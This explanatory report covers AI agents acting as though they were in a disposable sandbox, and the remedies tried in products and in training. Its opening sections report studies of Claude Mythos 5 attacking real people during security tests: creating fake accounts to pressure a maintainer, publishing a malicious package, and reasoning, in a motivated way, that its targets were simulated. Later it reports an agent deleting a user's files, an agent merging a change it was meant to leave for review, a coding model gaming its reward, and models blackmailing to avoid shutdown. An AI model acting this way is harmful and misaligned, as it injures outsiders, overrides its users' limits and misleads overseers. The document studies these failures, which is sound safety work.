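In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, tested how well models could carry out cyberattacks. Each agent had to retrieve a piece of protected data, called a flag, from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the cyber safeguards that Anthropic adds to its generally available models were off. In 9 of 43 runs, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations.

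In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, the person who decides which changes to accept. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the maintainer refused the change, and AISI (2026) states that no real-world harm resulted.

The agent was taking a test, so it had some reason to think that everything it found was part of the exercise. In its reasoning, it called the people it was targeting "personas". In August, AISI was still unsure how far the agent believed the scenario was fictional, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

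### Sixteen facts and one instruction

AISI's researchers then replayed the attack with different information (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). They started from the moment before the model submitted its malicious code, edited the model's summary of its earlier work, and let the model continue for up to 50 turns. Another model simulated the results of its commands so that nobody was at risk.

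The researchers first replaced words such as "personas" that presented real people as simulated. They then added up to 16 clarifications, including that the maintainer was outside the authorised targets, that an attack would affect real people, and that it wouldn't bring the model closer to the flag. They ran 225 replays for each of ten models, with 25 at each of nine levels from no clarifications to all 16.

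The clarifications did not reduce Mythos 5's attack rate. With all 16 included, the model continued the attack in every replay, though the researchers counted preparing an attack as continuing. They also questioned the model directly after it had read the same summaries. Once a summary contained about four clarifications, the model usually answered that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person.

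The belief explanation doesn't easily account for this result, because the model could draw the right conclusion from the summary and attacked anyway. When the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in only 3 of 25 replays. A habit would produce this pattern if facts about the setting don't change it but an instruction can override it. But every replay began with an attack already under way, so the model may just have been continuing it.

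### Making the internet look more real

Anthropic ran a similar experiment that started from an earlier point in a different incident. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during security exercises. The instructions stated that the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it.

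Anthropic went back to the point where the model was about to commit to this plan and changed the latest output to make the internet look more real or more fake. Realistic details, such as certificate information, made the model more likely to say the target might be real, from about 11% of continuations to 88%. It acted outside its sandbox in about 45% of continuations either way.

When a line stated outright that the host was on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by the original route, although in 22% of continuations it looked for a simulated way to upload it. So the model did distinguish between real and simulated targets, but only when the evidence was unambiguous.

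In another experiment, Anthropic inserted a user message that limited the scope to the systems named in the task. The table combines these results with AISI's.

| Information given to Mythos 5 | Where it appeared | What the model did | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 clarifications that the target was real and out of scope | Its own summary | Continued in 25 of 25 replays | Järviniemi and colleagues |
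| The same, plus an instruction not to attack | Its own summary | Continued in 3 of 25 replays | Järviniemi and colleagues |
| Signs that the service was real | Latest output | Acted outside the sandbox about 45% of the time, as it did without them | Anthropic |
| A plain statement that the host was on the public internet | Latest output | Never used the original route | Anthropic |
| A reminder of what was in scope | User message just before its next action | Stopped 90% of the time | Anthropic |
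| The same reminder | User message three turns earlier | Stopped 40% of the time | Anthropic |

The last two rows suggest that a model's own recent actions can outweigh an instruction within a few turns. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect. It comes from the text of the current run rather than from a habit learned in training, and it could explain part of AISI's result.

Mistaking real machines for tests can't explain all of the agents' behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated security challenges in which the model began with a summary of failed attempts at the authorised target. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs.

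### Whether the model believed what it read

The model may not have believed the clarifications. They appeared in its own notes, not in a message from a user, and the rest of the notes described how to continue the attack. The replays were also simulated, so a model that dismissed the clarifications would have been right. But Mythos 5's reasoning rarely raised the possibility that its command results were simulated (9% of the time in AISI's replays).

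An agent's answers to direct questions may not reflect what it believed during an attack. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked under conditions in which they said attacking would harm real people. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their conduct. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers when told that no operator would read them, compared with 13% otherwise.

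The model's belief that it was in a test may also have come from its conduct. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each command result from the PyPI incident on its own, and the copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly made that judgment in its reasoning for about 1% of its actions. When asked follow-up questions shortly after it chose its plan, it acknowledged possible real-world effects in about 88% of its answers. By action 250 of nearly 1,900, this had fallen to about 15%.

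Järviniemi and colleagues saw the same shift in replays with all 16 clarifications. As the attack went on, Mythos 5 more often said that the maintainer was simulated. A model acting as judge found that the new evidence counted against Mythos 5's answer in 18 of the 25 replays and supported it in only one.

They also listed 15 kinds of invalid argument that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. Mythos 5, in 90% of its answers, cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as evidence that the maintainer was part of the exercise, although many human developers keep such files. Every invalid argument they observed favoured concluding that the maintainer was simulated. They call this "motivated reasoning" and think the motive was probably to complete the task.

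A statement such as "this is only a test" may be a justification the model produces because it is already set on a course of action. If so, better information about the machine would change what the model says more than what it does. Anthropic found no evidence that the model knew its reasoning was misleading.

Two other Claude models in Anthropic's incidents behaved differently. An internal research model stopped attacking as soon as it realised that its target was real, as the belief explanation predicts, but it kept going in most replays of the same run. Claude Opus 4.7 already recognised that its target was a real company, but it attacked because it assumed that the company was part of the exercise and so wrongly thought the attack was permitted. Clues that nobody had authorised the attack significantly reduced how often it went ahead.

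### Newer models that suspect a test

Newer Claude models tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider less often in AISI's 100 scenarios. The table shows how often each model tried, and how often it correctly stated in its reasoning that its command results were fabricated.

| Model | Attempted delivery | Stated that results were fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Under 10% |
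| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Under 10% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Under 10% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Under 10% |

The model that attacked most often seldom said that its results were fabricated, so this belief can't explain the differences between models. It could explain much of GPT-6 Astra's behavior, though the attacks still broke its task's rules. GPT-5.5 held back mainly because it considered an attack impractical, so its zero is less reassuring than it looks. Opus 4.8 usually reached its text limit before finishing, so its 8% may be too low.

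Models can also suspect that somebody is testing their ethics, which gives them a reason to behave well. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of runs, while the newer Claude models raised it much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not tell whether those models had become safer or had become better at recognising the test.

Anthropic gives more credit to training. It hypothesises that changes to its training environments reduced biased reasoning in newer models. It also found that adding environments designed to teach good conduct reduced this reasoning on a separate test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes this as a disagreement between Anthropic and AISI. Both explanations could be partly right, since training can make a model both more careful and more suspicious.

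In Anthropic's own reconstruction of the PyPI case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time, and only after stating that the environment was simulated. These two models may act this way only when they believe the setting is simulated, in which case they would be safer on a machine they recognised as real. But an agent that concludes its environment is simulated because that is convenient could reach the same conclusion on a real machine.

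It is also becoming harder to separate good conduct from suspicion of being tested. In November, cheema (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that awareness of being tested had shaped a choice in 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 32% for Opus 5. Those percentages come from a judge's reading of the model's internal activity, and cheema complains that Anthropic barely estimates whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse.

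### From security exercises to users' computers

Agents doing ordinary work sometimes conclude that their surroundings are simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues cite a rate of 0.76%, which OpenAI measured in its staff's use of its models. At that rate, a company with millions of sessions would see this thousands of times. The figure doesn't show whether those agents were less careful.

The security exercises are an imperfect guide to such cases because they told the models to attack something. Anthropic considers the same behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, and Järviniemi and colleagues make no claim about tasks outside cybersecurity. A closer test would give an agent a routine clean-up job on a machine that held the only copy of some of a user's work, and would separately vary whether the agent knew the files were real and whether it was told to preserve them.

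The replays changed what the models read but not their training, so they can't show that sandboxes caused the behaviour. Anthropic's experiment with added training environments shows that training can reduce biased reasoning, but it doesn't show where that reasoning came from. AISI's researchers suspect that training favoured models that reach whatever conclusion lets them finish the task, but they had little information about that training. Anthropic had much more information and found examples of biased reasoning in its reinforcement learning runs. The rate did not rise during training, which counts against the idea that its sandboxes directly rewarded the behaviour.

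## Giving agents a machine like the ones they trained on

An agent that habitually runs Linux commands and deletes files freely does little harm on a disposable Linux machine. Developers can therefore leave the model unchanged and bring the user's work to such a machine. This would also help when an agent assumes it is in a disposable container, because the assumption would then be correct.

Coding products do this in four main ways:

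| Form | What it makes similar to a training sandbox | What still differs |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud container with a copy of the project | Linux, bash, no display, disposable files, usually no internet | Somebody owns the original and will use the result |
| Windows Subsystem for Linux | Linux and bash | The files last and belong to the user; desktop programs run outside it |
| A bash program installed on Windows | The shell and its syntax | Windows programs, file locks and all the user's files |
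| Restricted zone on the user's machine | Limited network access and fewer files to damage | The operating system, unless it is Linux, and real files inside the zone |

### A copy in the cloud

Codex creates a container for each cloud task, where OpenAI first runs any set-up script, which can use the internet. Before the agent starts, OpenAI removes stored secrets such as passwords and, unless the user has chosen otherwise, cuts off the internet. The agent then works entirely through the terminal. The user gets back an answer and a list of changed lines, and decides whether to merge the changes into the project. Apart from that review, the process closely resembles a training rollout. According to Cursor's *Cloud Environment Setup*, its cloud agents also work on isolated Ubuntu machines with copies of the user's repositories.

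The copy is often incomplete. According to Anthropic, a Claude cloud session normally downloads the project from GitHub, so it lacks any work the user hasn't pushed there. When Claude Code uploads the project from the user's computer instead, it leaves out files that Git doesn't track.

In a normal cloud session, the developer's unfinished rewrite, password file and small database stay on her laptop, where the agent can't destroy them. But the agent also can't test its work against the database, and its changes may conflict with her rewrite when she merges them.

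### Linux and bash on a Windows computer

An agent inside Windows Subsystem for Linux (currently WSL2) can use bash, Linux file locations and Linux tools. But the user's Windows drive appears there as the folder `/mnt/c`, so the agent may still be able to reach her documents.

OpenAI's *Windows* guide for Codex advises WSL2 users to keep their projects in the Linux home folder, where file access is faster. If an agent with full access repeated the `$HOME` mistake there, it would probably delete the projects but not the Windows documents.

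An agent in WSL2 may also be unable to run the program it is working on. Anthropic says that in Claude Code, a sandbox setting determines whether a restricted command can start a Windows program from inside WSL2.

Git Bash changes less. It comes with Git for Windows and runs bash directly on the user's system, so the double ampersand and Linux quoting work. It also removes an accidental protection, because `rm -rf build` produces an error in PowerShell but deletes the folder in Git Bash. The files still belong to the user, so a careless habit can become more dangerous once the agent's commands work.

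On Windows, Claude Code originally depended on Git Bash. In late March 2026, Anthropic added a PowerShell tool as an optional preview, so that Claude could use Windows file paths without translating them through Git Bash. About five weeks later, Claude Code no longer required Git for Windows and used PowerShell when bash was missing, according to Anthropic's *Week 18 · April 27* (2026). By December, Anthropic had made the PowerShell tool the default for most Windows accounts and told users that Claude treats it as the primary shell. Claude can still use Git Bash for bash scripts if it is installed.

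Codex also uses PowerShell by default, so both companies have moved from the shell agents use best towards the user's own shell.

They have also made PowerShell behave a little more like Linux. In January, Codex began opening PowerShell sessions in UTF-8, according to OpenAI's *Codex changelog* (2026). Claude Code makes the `>` operator write UTF-8 files even in PowerShell 5.1, where it normally writes UTF-16. These changes remove one source of error without moving the agent to another system.

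### Restrictions on the user's own machine

A restricted zone leaves the agent on the user's computer but limits what its commands can change. On macOS and Linux, Codex uses isolation features built into the operating system. Windows has no ready-made equivalent that suits a coding agent, as OpenAI engineer David Wiesen explains in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*. When he joined the Codex team in September 2025, Windows users had to either approve nearly every command or give the agent full access.

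Wiesen's team considered Windows Sandbox, a disposable Windows desktop included in some editions of Windows. They rejected it partly because Codex needs to work with the user's actual project, tools and settings, which a disposable desktop doesn't have. Windows Sandbox is also unavailable on Windows Home.

Instead, they created an artificial identity that can write only in the project folder and other places the user has chosen. Codex attaches this identity to each command. Windows then lets a command change a file only if both the artificial identity and the account running the command have permission. In the stronger version, that account also belongs to Codex. Vaughan (2026), in *Inside the Codex Windows Sandbox*, describes two such accounts. The firewall cuts one off from the internet, and the other runs commands that the user allows online.

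On Windows, these rules also protect part of the developer's project. Codex doesn't let restricted commands write to `.git`, the folder where Git keeps its records. `git reset --hard` needs to write there, so it should fail and leave her unfinished rewrite intact, but `git clean -xfd` could still delete her password file and database because it doesn't need to write to that folder.

Claude Code has a comparable zone on macOS, Linux and WSL2, but not on native Windows. By default, commands run in the zone can read most of the computer but change only the current project. In October 2026, Anthropic (2026) added a setting that stops Claude's file-editing tools from writing outside the working folders in every permission mode. The setting doesn't cover shell commands. A Windows user therefore gets stronger protection by moving the agent to Linux, whether or not its command habits are a problem.

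### One developer's reasons for leaving Windows

Domenic Denicola, a software developer, tried many setups before settling on running Claude Code and Codex in a Linux virtual machine on his home desktop. He says agentic coding is "essentially impossible on Windows" because agents' training relies heavily on bash and other Unix tools. He complains that even agents that support PowerShell have trouble with quotation marks and UTF-8 text. Judging by the models he mentions, he wrote this around mid-2026.

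His complaints match real differences between the shells, but he gives no failure rates and didn't test his explanation about training. "Impossible" is too strong as a general claim, since agents solved some of the repairs on SWE-bench-Live/Windows. The shell was also only one of his reasons for moving. He wanted to run several agents at once, and he wanted them to keep working when he closed his laptop and to stop asking for approval.

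The virtual machine has no graphical desktop. Denicola hasn't found this a problem, because his agents install tools for controlling a browser or simulating a display when they need them. He has turned off approval prompts and given the agents full access inside the machine. He accepts that an agent could wipe its home folder, and regularly sends his work to GitHub so he would lose little.

His agents also have his GitHub login, so they can make changes outside the virtual machine that deleting the machine would not undo. He once asked GPT-5.6 Sol to propose a change and get it merged, intending it to wait for review, but it merged the change immediately.

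### Three people with different work

A programmer with a web project in Git can send it to a cloud container with little trouble. She can keep working while the agent works, because Git can combine two sets of changes to a text file and mark where they conflict.

Windows software is the main exception. Denicola works on native Windows apps on his own computers, where he restricts the agents' permissions. In *OS-Bench*, solutions that worked on Linux often had no confirmed pass on Windows, so a programmer who gets Windows code from a Linux container still has to test it on Windows.

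Suppose an accountant has a client's year-end workbook open in Excel. Two totals differ by £900, and she wants to know why. She can save the workbook and send the agent a copy to examine with Python, which is enough if she only needs an explanation.

If she also wants the agent to correct the workbook, the correction has to get back into her version. If she adds 12 invoices while the agent is working, she ends up with two workbooks, one with the correction and one with the invoices, and Git can't merge them the way it can merge two versions of a program. She could stop editing the workbook until the agent finishes, or ask it for a list of cells to change by hand.

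The copy may also lack things the original depends on, such as linked workbooks or a live connection to the firm's accounting system. And a Linux container doesn't have Excel to run the workbook's macros.

When Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, runs locally, it executes code in a Linux virtual machine, while its file tools read and write directly in folders the user has connected, according to Anthropic. The accountant wouldn't need to send the workbook anywhere, but the agent could damage the original.

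According to the developer site DZone, a user asked Cowork to "clean up" a folder on the day it launched in January 2026. Cowork ran `rm -rf` inside its Linux machine and permanently deleted 11 GB of the user's files. Anthropic later added a prompt that asks for permission before deletion. The agent had the operating system and shell it could probably use best, but that didn't stop it from deleting files it shouldn't have.

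Cowork sessions now run in Anthropic's cloud by default, according to MyWorkDrive's *How to Use Claude Cowork with On-Prem File Servers (No Migration Required)*. From there, the agent can't connect directly to a company's internal file server. MyWorkDrive sells remote access to such servers, so it has an interest in pointing this out.

An office worker's task may be impossible to copy at all. Suppose she wants to reschedule a job interview. The agent has to find the candidate's email in Outlook, change the booking in the company's room-reservation program, update a personnel system and tell two colleagues in Teams. She is signed in to all four programs, and most of the information is on servers rather than on her computer.

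Her employer could install the same programs in a virtual machine and let the agent sign in as her. But the agent's email would still reach the real candidate, the interview room would still change for everyone, and discarding the virtual machine afterwards would not recall the email. With test accounts, the agent could practise safely but could not move the real interview.

Copying therefore works only while the result stays in files that the user can inspect before accepting them. Some programs can be operated only through a graphical interface, and for these Anthropic offers computer use, a feature that lets Claude control the user's screen. It runs on the actual desktop and asks permission for each program. The agent then works directly in the user's own programs and accounts instead of inside a disposable machine.

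### Instructions and approval prompts

When the work can't be moved, developers can tell the agent what kind of machine it is on, or make it ask before taking risky actions. Instructions can have a large effect, as OpenAI found when it ran its break-in test with the prompt and harness from its products. But the model may not follow an instruction, and the instruction's influence can fade within a few turns, as it did in Anthropic's replays with Mythos 5.

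Approval prompts also depend on the user's attention. Anthropic warns of "approval fatigue", in which people who repeatedly click "approve" pay less attention to what they are approving. Even an attentive user may not understand the command. A prompt to delete `$HOME` would look harmless to someone who believed the agent had just set `$HOME` to a temporary folder.

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most permission prompts with a classifier, a model that checks whether an action looks safe. Anthropic does not count this as isolation, because the classifier checks one action at a time and doesn't limit what an approved command can reach. Restrictions enforced by the operating system are more dependable. OpenAI argues that they let users avoid relying on the agent's intentions alone.

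### Cheap protection that users can switch off

Moving or restricting an agent requires no retraining and can work with any model. Enforced limits also help regardless of what causes a mistake. If an agent can't write outside the project folder, it can't delete the user's photographs through habit, a false belief or a badly written command.

Some of these protections take effort to set up. OpenAI's stronger Windows sandbox needs an administrator's approval, and some workplaces block it. Codex then uses a weaker version, which blocks internet access mainly by changing settings that a program can ignore. Cowork's virtual machine needs a Windows feature that may be switched off. Dartmouth's *Claude Cowork* (2026) tells staff and students who lack an administrator password to contact the IT desk.

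A more serious weakness is that people turn off protections that get in their way. Most of the July deletions that OpenAI investigated happened in full-access mode. A restricted zone can make people less likely to turn protections off, because it lets the agent run ordinary commands without asking. But some legitimate commands need the internet or files outside the zone. Both Codex and Claude Code can then ask the user to let a command run without restrictions, which adds another approval prompt.

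Anthropic advises people who skip permission prompts to do so only inside a container, a virtual machine or a similar boundary around the whole agent. Denicola's arrangement follows that advice and suits a programmer who can restore his work from GitHub. The office worker can't do the same, because the agent has to act in her real accounts. The agent also keeps whatever habits it learned in training, since none of these measures changes the model.

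## Making training environments more like users' computers

The other remedy is to change the training to teach the model different habits. Developers have tried copying users' machines, varying the training environment, simulating it with a model, and training on real user sessions. A more realistic training environment doesn't necessarily make an agent more careful, because the agent still learns whatever earns reward there.

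### Copying the machine

TikTok's owner, ByteDance, built a platform of several thousand virtual machines running Windows, Ubuntu and Android for its agent UI-TARS-2. According to *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025), the agent reads screenshots, clicks and types, and can also use a terminal. The graphical interface and the terminal share a file system, so the agent can download a file in a browser and then process it with shell commands.

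ByteDance also collected data from computers in everyday use by installing a recording tool on annotators' own machines. It had them describe their thinking aloud as they worked. Experts demonstrated complex tasks, and novices worked out how to do unfamiliar ones. The company used these recordings to extend the model's pretraining, before any reinforcement learning.

The reinforcement learning ByteDance describes covered less than the platform could offer. Most of the tasks on graphical interfaces took place in a browser, where the agent looked up information or operated ordinary websites. ByteDance drew the website-operation tasks from 690 sites and excluded those that required a login. Excluding them makes training easier to run but leaves out email, banking and work systems, where a mistake can affect other people.

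Reinforcement learning still improved the agent outside the browser. Its score rose from 43.0% to 47.5% on OSWorld and from 64.6% to 73.3% on AndroidWorld, a benchmark of phone tasks. On WindowsAgentArena, UI-TARS-2 scored 50.6%, compared with 42.1% for the previous version, but the versions differed in too many ways to attribute the gain to training on Windows machines. The agent in *OS-Helix* later scored higher on that benchmark with no Windows training, although it had a newer base model and could run code.

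Scoring is a bigger problem for using realistic desktops to teach agents to be careful. ByteDance had no program that could check the general website tasks, so it had UI-TARS-2 itself judge whether each attempt had succeeded, based on the attempt's text and last five screenshots. On 300 human-labelled attempts, the model too often accepted failures as successes. ByteDance found that training worked anyway, perhaps because failed attempts also contain many correct steps. But a judge that checks for a finished task could easily miss that the agent had deleted a folder 20 steps earlier.

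Coding tasks can have more reliable tests, but each project has to be running first. RepoLaunch, the system that Li and colleagues used to make their Windows benchmark, does this setup with a series of agents. One reads the project's files and chooses a starting image. Another installs the necessary software and compiles the code, searching the web when it gets stuck. A third checks that most of the tests pass, and a fourth reduces the command history to a short list of commands that can rebuild and test the project after each change.

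RepoLaunch built 70.5% of the Windows projects. On Linux, its success rate ranged from 72.1% for Rust projects to 92.0% for C# projects. Finding and installing the right dependencies was especially difficult on Windows, where the researchers allowed the installing agent 90 steps instead of 60. Across all projects, preparing each one cost an average of about $1.70 in model fees. The experiments also used three Linux and three Windows machines for 30 days.

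Even so, bug reports became finished tasks at almost the same rate on both systems, 12.0% on Windows and 12.8% on Linux. More of the Windows reports passed the first check, which removed unclear descriptions, and this made up for the failed builds. The difficulty of building Windows projects is therefore a weak reason to train coding agents only on Linux.

These Windows environments are still containers running Windows Server, without a desktop or an owner. An agent could practise using PowerShell, Windows file paths and locked files in them, but not working around an accountant's open copy of Excel. Li and colleagues report that the developers of GLM-5, a Chinese open model, have used RepoLaunch to make tasks. Li and colleagues didn't train an agent on the Windows tasks, so they haven't measured how much such practice would help.

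### Varying what used to be constant

Training environments don't have to match any particular machine. Roboticists who train in simulation often use domain randomisation, changing the colours, lighting and friction at random between attempts so that a robot can't rely on any one setting. In the toy model of the leftover folder, this would mean setting x to 1 in some rollouts, so that training could change w, the agent's response to signs of an owner.

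*EnvHarness* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to add variation without rebuilding an environment. The software sits between the agent and the environment and can make three kinds of changes. A "Stage" takes actions before the agent starts. In ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, it might hide a mug in a closed drawer. A "Contract" changes the rules or what the agent sees, for example by cutting off a room's description after two sentences. A "Chain" joins two tasks into one.

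A second program, EnvRigger, chooses the Stages and Contracts. It runs the agent, looks for a weakness in the attempts, and writes a change that targets that weakness. It runs the agent again and keeps the change only if the new version is challenging but still possible. EnvRigger uses the same model as the agent, so the agent isn't learning from a stronger model.

The largest improvement, 9.0 points, came without reinforcement learning. Huang and colleagues had a model write short lessons based on its attempts, then gave it those lessons in new tasks without changing its weights. On unfamiliar kinds of ALFWorld task, it succeeded 61.4% of the time with lessons from the original environments and 70.4% with lessons from the varied ones. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of bug-fixing tasks, the gain was 2.7 points, about the same as the variation between runs, but the agent needed 9.8% fewer steps.

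With reinforcement learning instead, the benefit of varied training was less general. Success on familiar kinds of ALFWorld task rose from 81.4% to 87.9%, while success on unfamiliar kinds fell from 89.6% to 88.8%. The drop is small enough to be due to chance, but varied training did not help on the unfamiliar tasks, which are the closest equivalent to a user's computer.

EnvHarness always keeps the original test of success, which helps reliability but makes it harder to teach agents to be careful. Suppose a developer uses a Stage to put somebody's half-written letter in the leftover folder. If the test still checks only the task, deleting the folder without looking scores slightly higher than inspecting it. The gradient for w is now positive, so the agent learns to disregard the letter. To teach the agent to look first, the score has to reflect what happens to the letter, much as OpenAI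 rewarded its agents for leaving a simulated user's edits alone.

A Contract could instead block every deletion until the agent has listed the folder's contents. Huang and colleagues similarly dealt with agents that submitted untested code by rejecting each submission until the agent had run the tests. But an agent could learn to list a folder's contents and then delete the folder regardless of what was in it.

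MiniMax, another Chinese developer, varied the harness after noticing large differences in performance that came from the harness rather than the model. Its training system doesn't need details of how a harness works inside, because the harness sends requests to the system as it would to any model. According to MiniMax's *Forge*, a February 2026 account of the system, the company connected hundreds of types of harness with thousands of formats for calling tools.

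MiniMax describes the resulting gains as consistent, even with harnesses whose workings it couldn't see. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show whether the model would do better in an unfamiliar harness than a model trained in only one. The company also rewards agents for finishing sooner than other attempts at the same task. Users like fast agents, but if inspecting a folder takes extra time, this reward encourages agents to skip the inspection.

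### Why near-copies of a test may not help

Developers can't train a model on every situation a user might create, so the usefulness of varied training depends on how well its lessons carry over to new situations. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied this with a different kind of bad behaviour. In tests with fictional scenarios, Anthropic's Claude 4 models had sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. The models were acting as agents with tools in these tests, but nearly all of Anthropic's training against harmful behaviour had used chats without tools.

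The researchers think this gap was largely responsible. This is the reverse of the sandbox problem, because the model had learned careful behaviour in one setting and failed to apply it in another.

The researchers first trained the assistant on scenarios that closely resembled the tests. About 10,000 examples in which it behaved well reduced misbehaviour on the tests only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the assistant's reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set brought it to about 1%. But training on near-copies of the tests did not improve the results of separate automated audits, so a developer could mistake a better test score for a better model.

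A much less similar set of examples, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave advice, worked better. Training on 3 million tokens of these conversations produced the same improvement as about 85 million tokens of near-copies, and the model also did better on an older version of the audit.

They also varied the reinforcement learning environments by adding descriptions of tools that the model never needed and making the instructions more diverse. These changes made behaviour on the tests improve a little faster, even though they had nothing to do with the correct answer.

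For deletion, this suggests that a developer shouldn't train on a hundred versions of the `$HOME` mistake and then test on another version. GPT-5.3-Codex had a similar weakness, scoring well on OpenAI's ordinary test of protecting a user's edits but very badly on the harder one. Still, blackmail is easier to reason about in words than a shell variable. A model could give excellent advice about respecting other people's property and still fail to check which folder a command will delete. Kutasov and colleagues also don't expect their methods to stop a model from gaming rewards in environments that encourage it.

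### Simulating the computer with a language model

A developer can also replace the practice machine with a second language model, which predicts what a real computer would return when the agent writes a command. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes such a simulator, which Alibaba's Qwen team trained on more than 10 million recorded interactions. It covers seven settings, including terminals, websites, phones and desktops. For graphical programs, it produces a text description of the windows and buttons rather than an image.

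This kind of simulation removes the need for a virtual machine and makes every command harmless. It also lets the developer request unusual conditions in plain language. In one example, the simulated machine has only 2 GB of free disk space, so an installation fails halfway through. A developer could also request a laptop that holds the only copy of a client's accounts.

The simulator may be less reliable for the machines that sandboxes leave out. The team recorded its graphical interactions on Ubuntu, macOS and Android machines and did not mention Windows. A simulated PowerShell might therefore accept a command that the real one would reject, and the agent would learn to use that command without anyone noticing.

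The benefits of simulated practice depended on the simulator and its instructions. The team generated 4,000 tasks and trained an agent on them. The tasks resembled those on OpenClaw, an agent platform that people use for email, scheduling and file management.

| Training | Claw-Eval | QwenClawBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.4 | 47.9 |
| Practice with a general-purpose model as simulator | 66.7 | 47.8 |
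| Practice with Qwen-AgentWorld as simulator | 69.7 | 55.0 |

Practice in the Qwen-AgentWorld simulator at first lowered an agent's score on Tool Decathlon, a benchmark that covers 32 applications, from 32.4% to 31.5%. The score rose to 36.1% only after the team told the simulator which errors and partial results to produce.

Another of the team's experiments illustrates how an environment can create a habit. The team trained two copies of a model to search for information, one with a live search engine and the other with a simulated engine instructed to give only partial answers in the snippets below each link. Over the first 60 training steps, the copy using the simulated engine went from opening about 2.5 full pages per attempt to about 4.0. The copy using the live engine went from 2.5 to 1.5, because real snippets often contained enough to answer the question.

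Both copies had the same pretraining, so that can't explain why they diverged. The snippets are a very plausible cause, though they weren't the only difference, since the simulated questions were also about invented worlds. Although the simulation was less realistic, the copy trained in it also did better on a benchmark of real searches, at 50.3% compared with 45.6%.

Other developers are less willing to give up real websites. For *WebGym*, Bai, Taymanov and colleagues (2026) assembled nearly 300,000 tasks on real sites, arguing that the web changes too much and varies too widely for small or artificial sets of tasks to be enough. In *How we Made Scalable Long-Horizon RL Environments for Browser Use*, Yue accepts that copies of websites are reproducible and easy to check, but prefers tasks drawn from real user traffic on the live web.

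Microsoft's *Echoverse* puts more effort into a small number of simulated applications. It has twelve practice worlds with realistic data, and one user's changes appear consistently on other users' screens. An agent could therefore practise cancelling a colleague's meeting and see the consequences. Doing this on the live web would require either the colleague's consent or a real meeting that nobody would mind losing.

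### Learning from real use

Cursor has used its customers' sessions as training data for Composer, its coding model. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that a programmer's computer is fairly easy to simulate, but the programmer is much harder to simulate. Training on real sessions avoids simulating either.

AI Beat's *the agent learns to dodge* (March 2026) describes how Cursor trains its model on users' sessions. Cursor gives users the current version of the model, collects billions of tokens from their sessions and converts their reactions into rewards. It then updates the model, runs a set of tests and releases the new version if the results haven't clearly worsened. The cycle takes about five hours, which keeps the training data close to what the current model would do. This matters because each update is noisy.

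In a comparison between versions of Composer 1.5, the model's edits remained in users' code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%, and responses came 10.3% faster. The changes are modest, but Cursor can repeat the cycle several times a day. Jain's *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* reports that when Cursor earlier used the method on the model that suggests code as a programmer types, the model made 21% fewer suggestions and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

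Composer still found loopholes in the reward when it was trained with real users. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the model made an invalid tool call, so the model learned to make invalid calls deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, to avoid a bad score. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

The other loophole let Composer avoid a penalty by asking for clarification instead of making a risky edit, because part of the reward depended on the quality of its edits. It began to ask too many questions and edit much less often, until Cursor noticed and changed the reward. Agents trained in ordinary sandboxes tend to have the opposite problem and ask too few questions.

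Users' reactions are also a poor guide to damage they discover late. Most of Composer's feedback arrives within an hour of an edit, but someone may not miss a deleted folder until the end of the tax year. A customer who loses everything may stop using the product. In either case, Cursor may not receive a dissatisfied reply that it can connect to the command responsible.

The method raises questions about consent and privacy that Jackson and colleagues don't discuss. To update the model, the training software needs the history h that led to each action, and on a real computer h can include source code, emails and customer records. The person using the agent may agree to this use of h, but can't necessarily agree on behalf of an employer or the people named in a spreadsheet. A developer could remove names and passwords first, but might miss some or delete details that explained why the user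 was unhappy.

The model's experiments can also harm users. With this method, an agent that tries a worse way of cleaning up a folder may lose a customer's folder, whereas in a sandbox it would only get less reward. Developers can reduce the risk by checking each version first and limiting what it can delete, but then the agent gets less practice in the situations where care matters most.

### Dividing a training budget

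Suppose a developer has a training budget of 100,000 units. A Linux rollout uses 1 unit and a Windows desktop rollout uses 5, an invented ratio. Users will give the agent 70% of its tasks on Windows and 30% on Linux. The developer must decide how to split the budget between the two.

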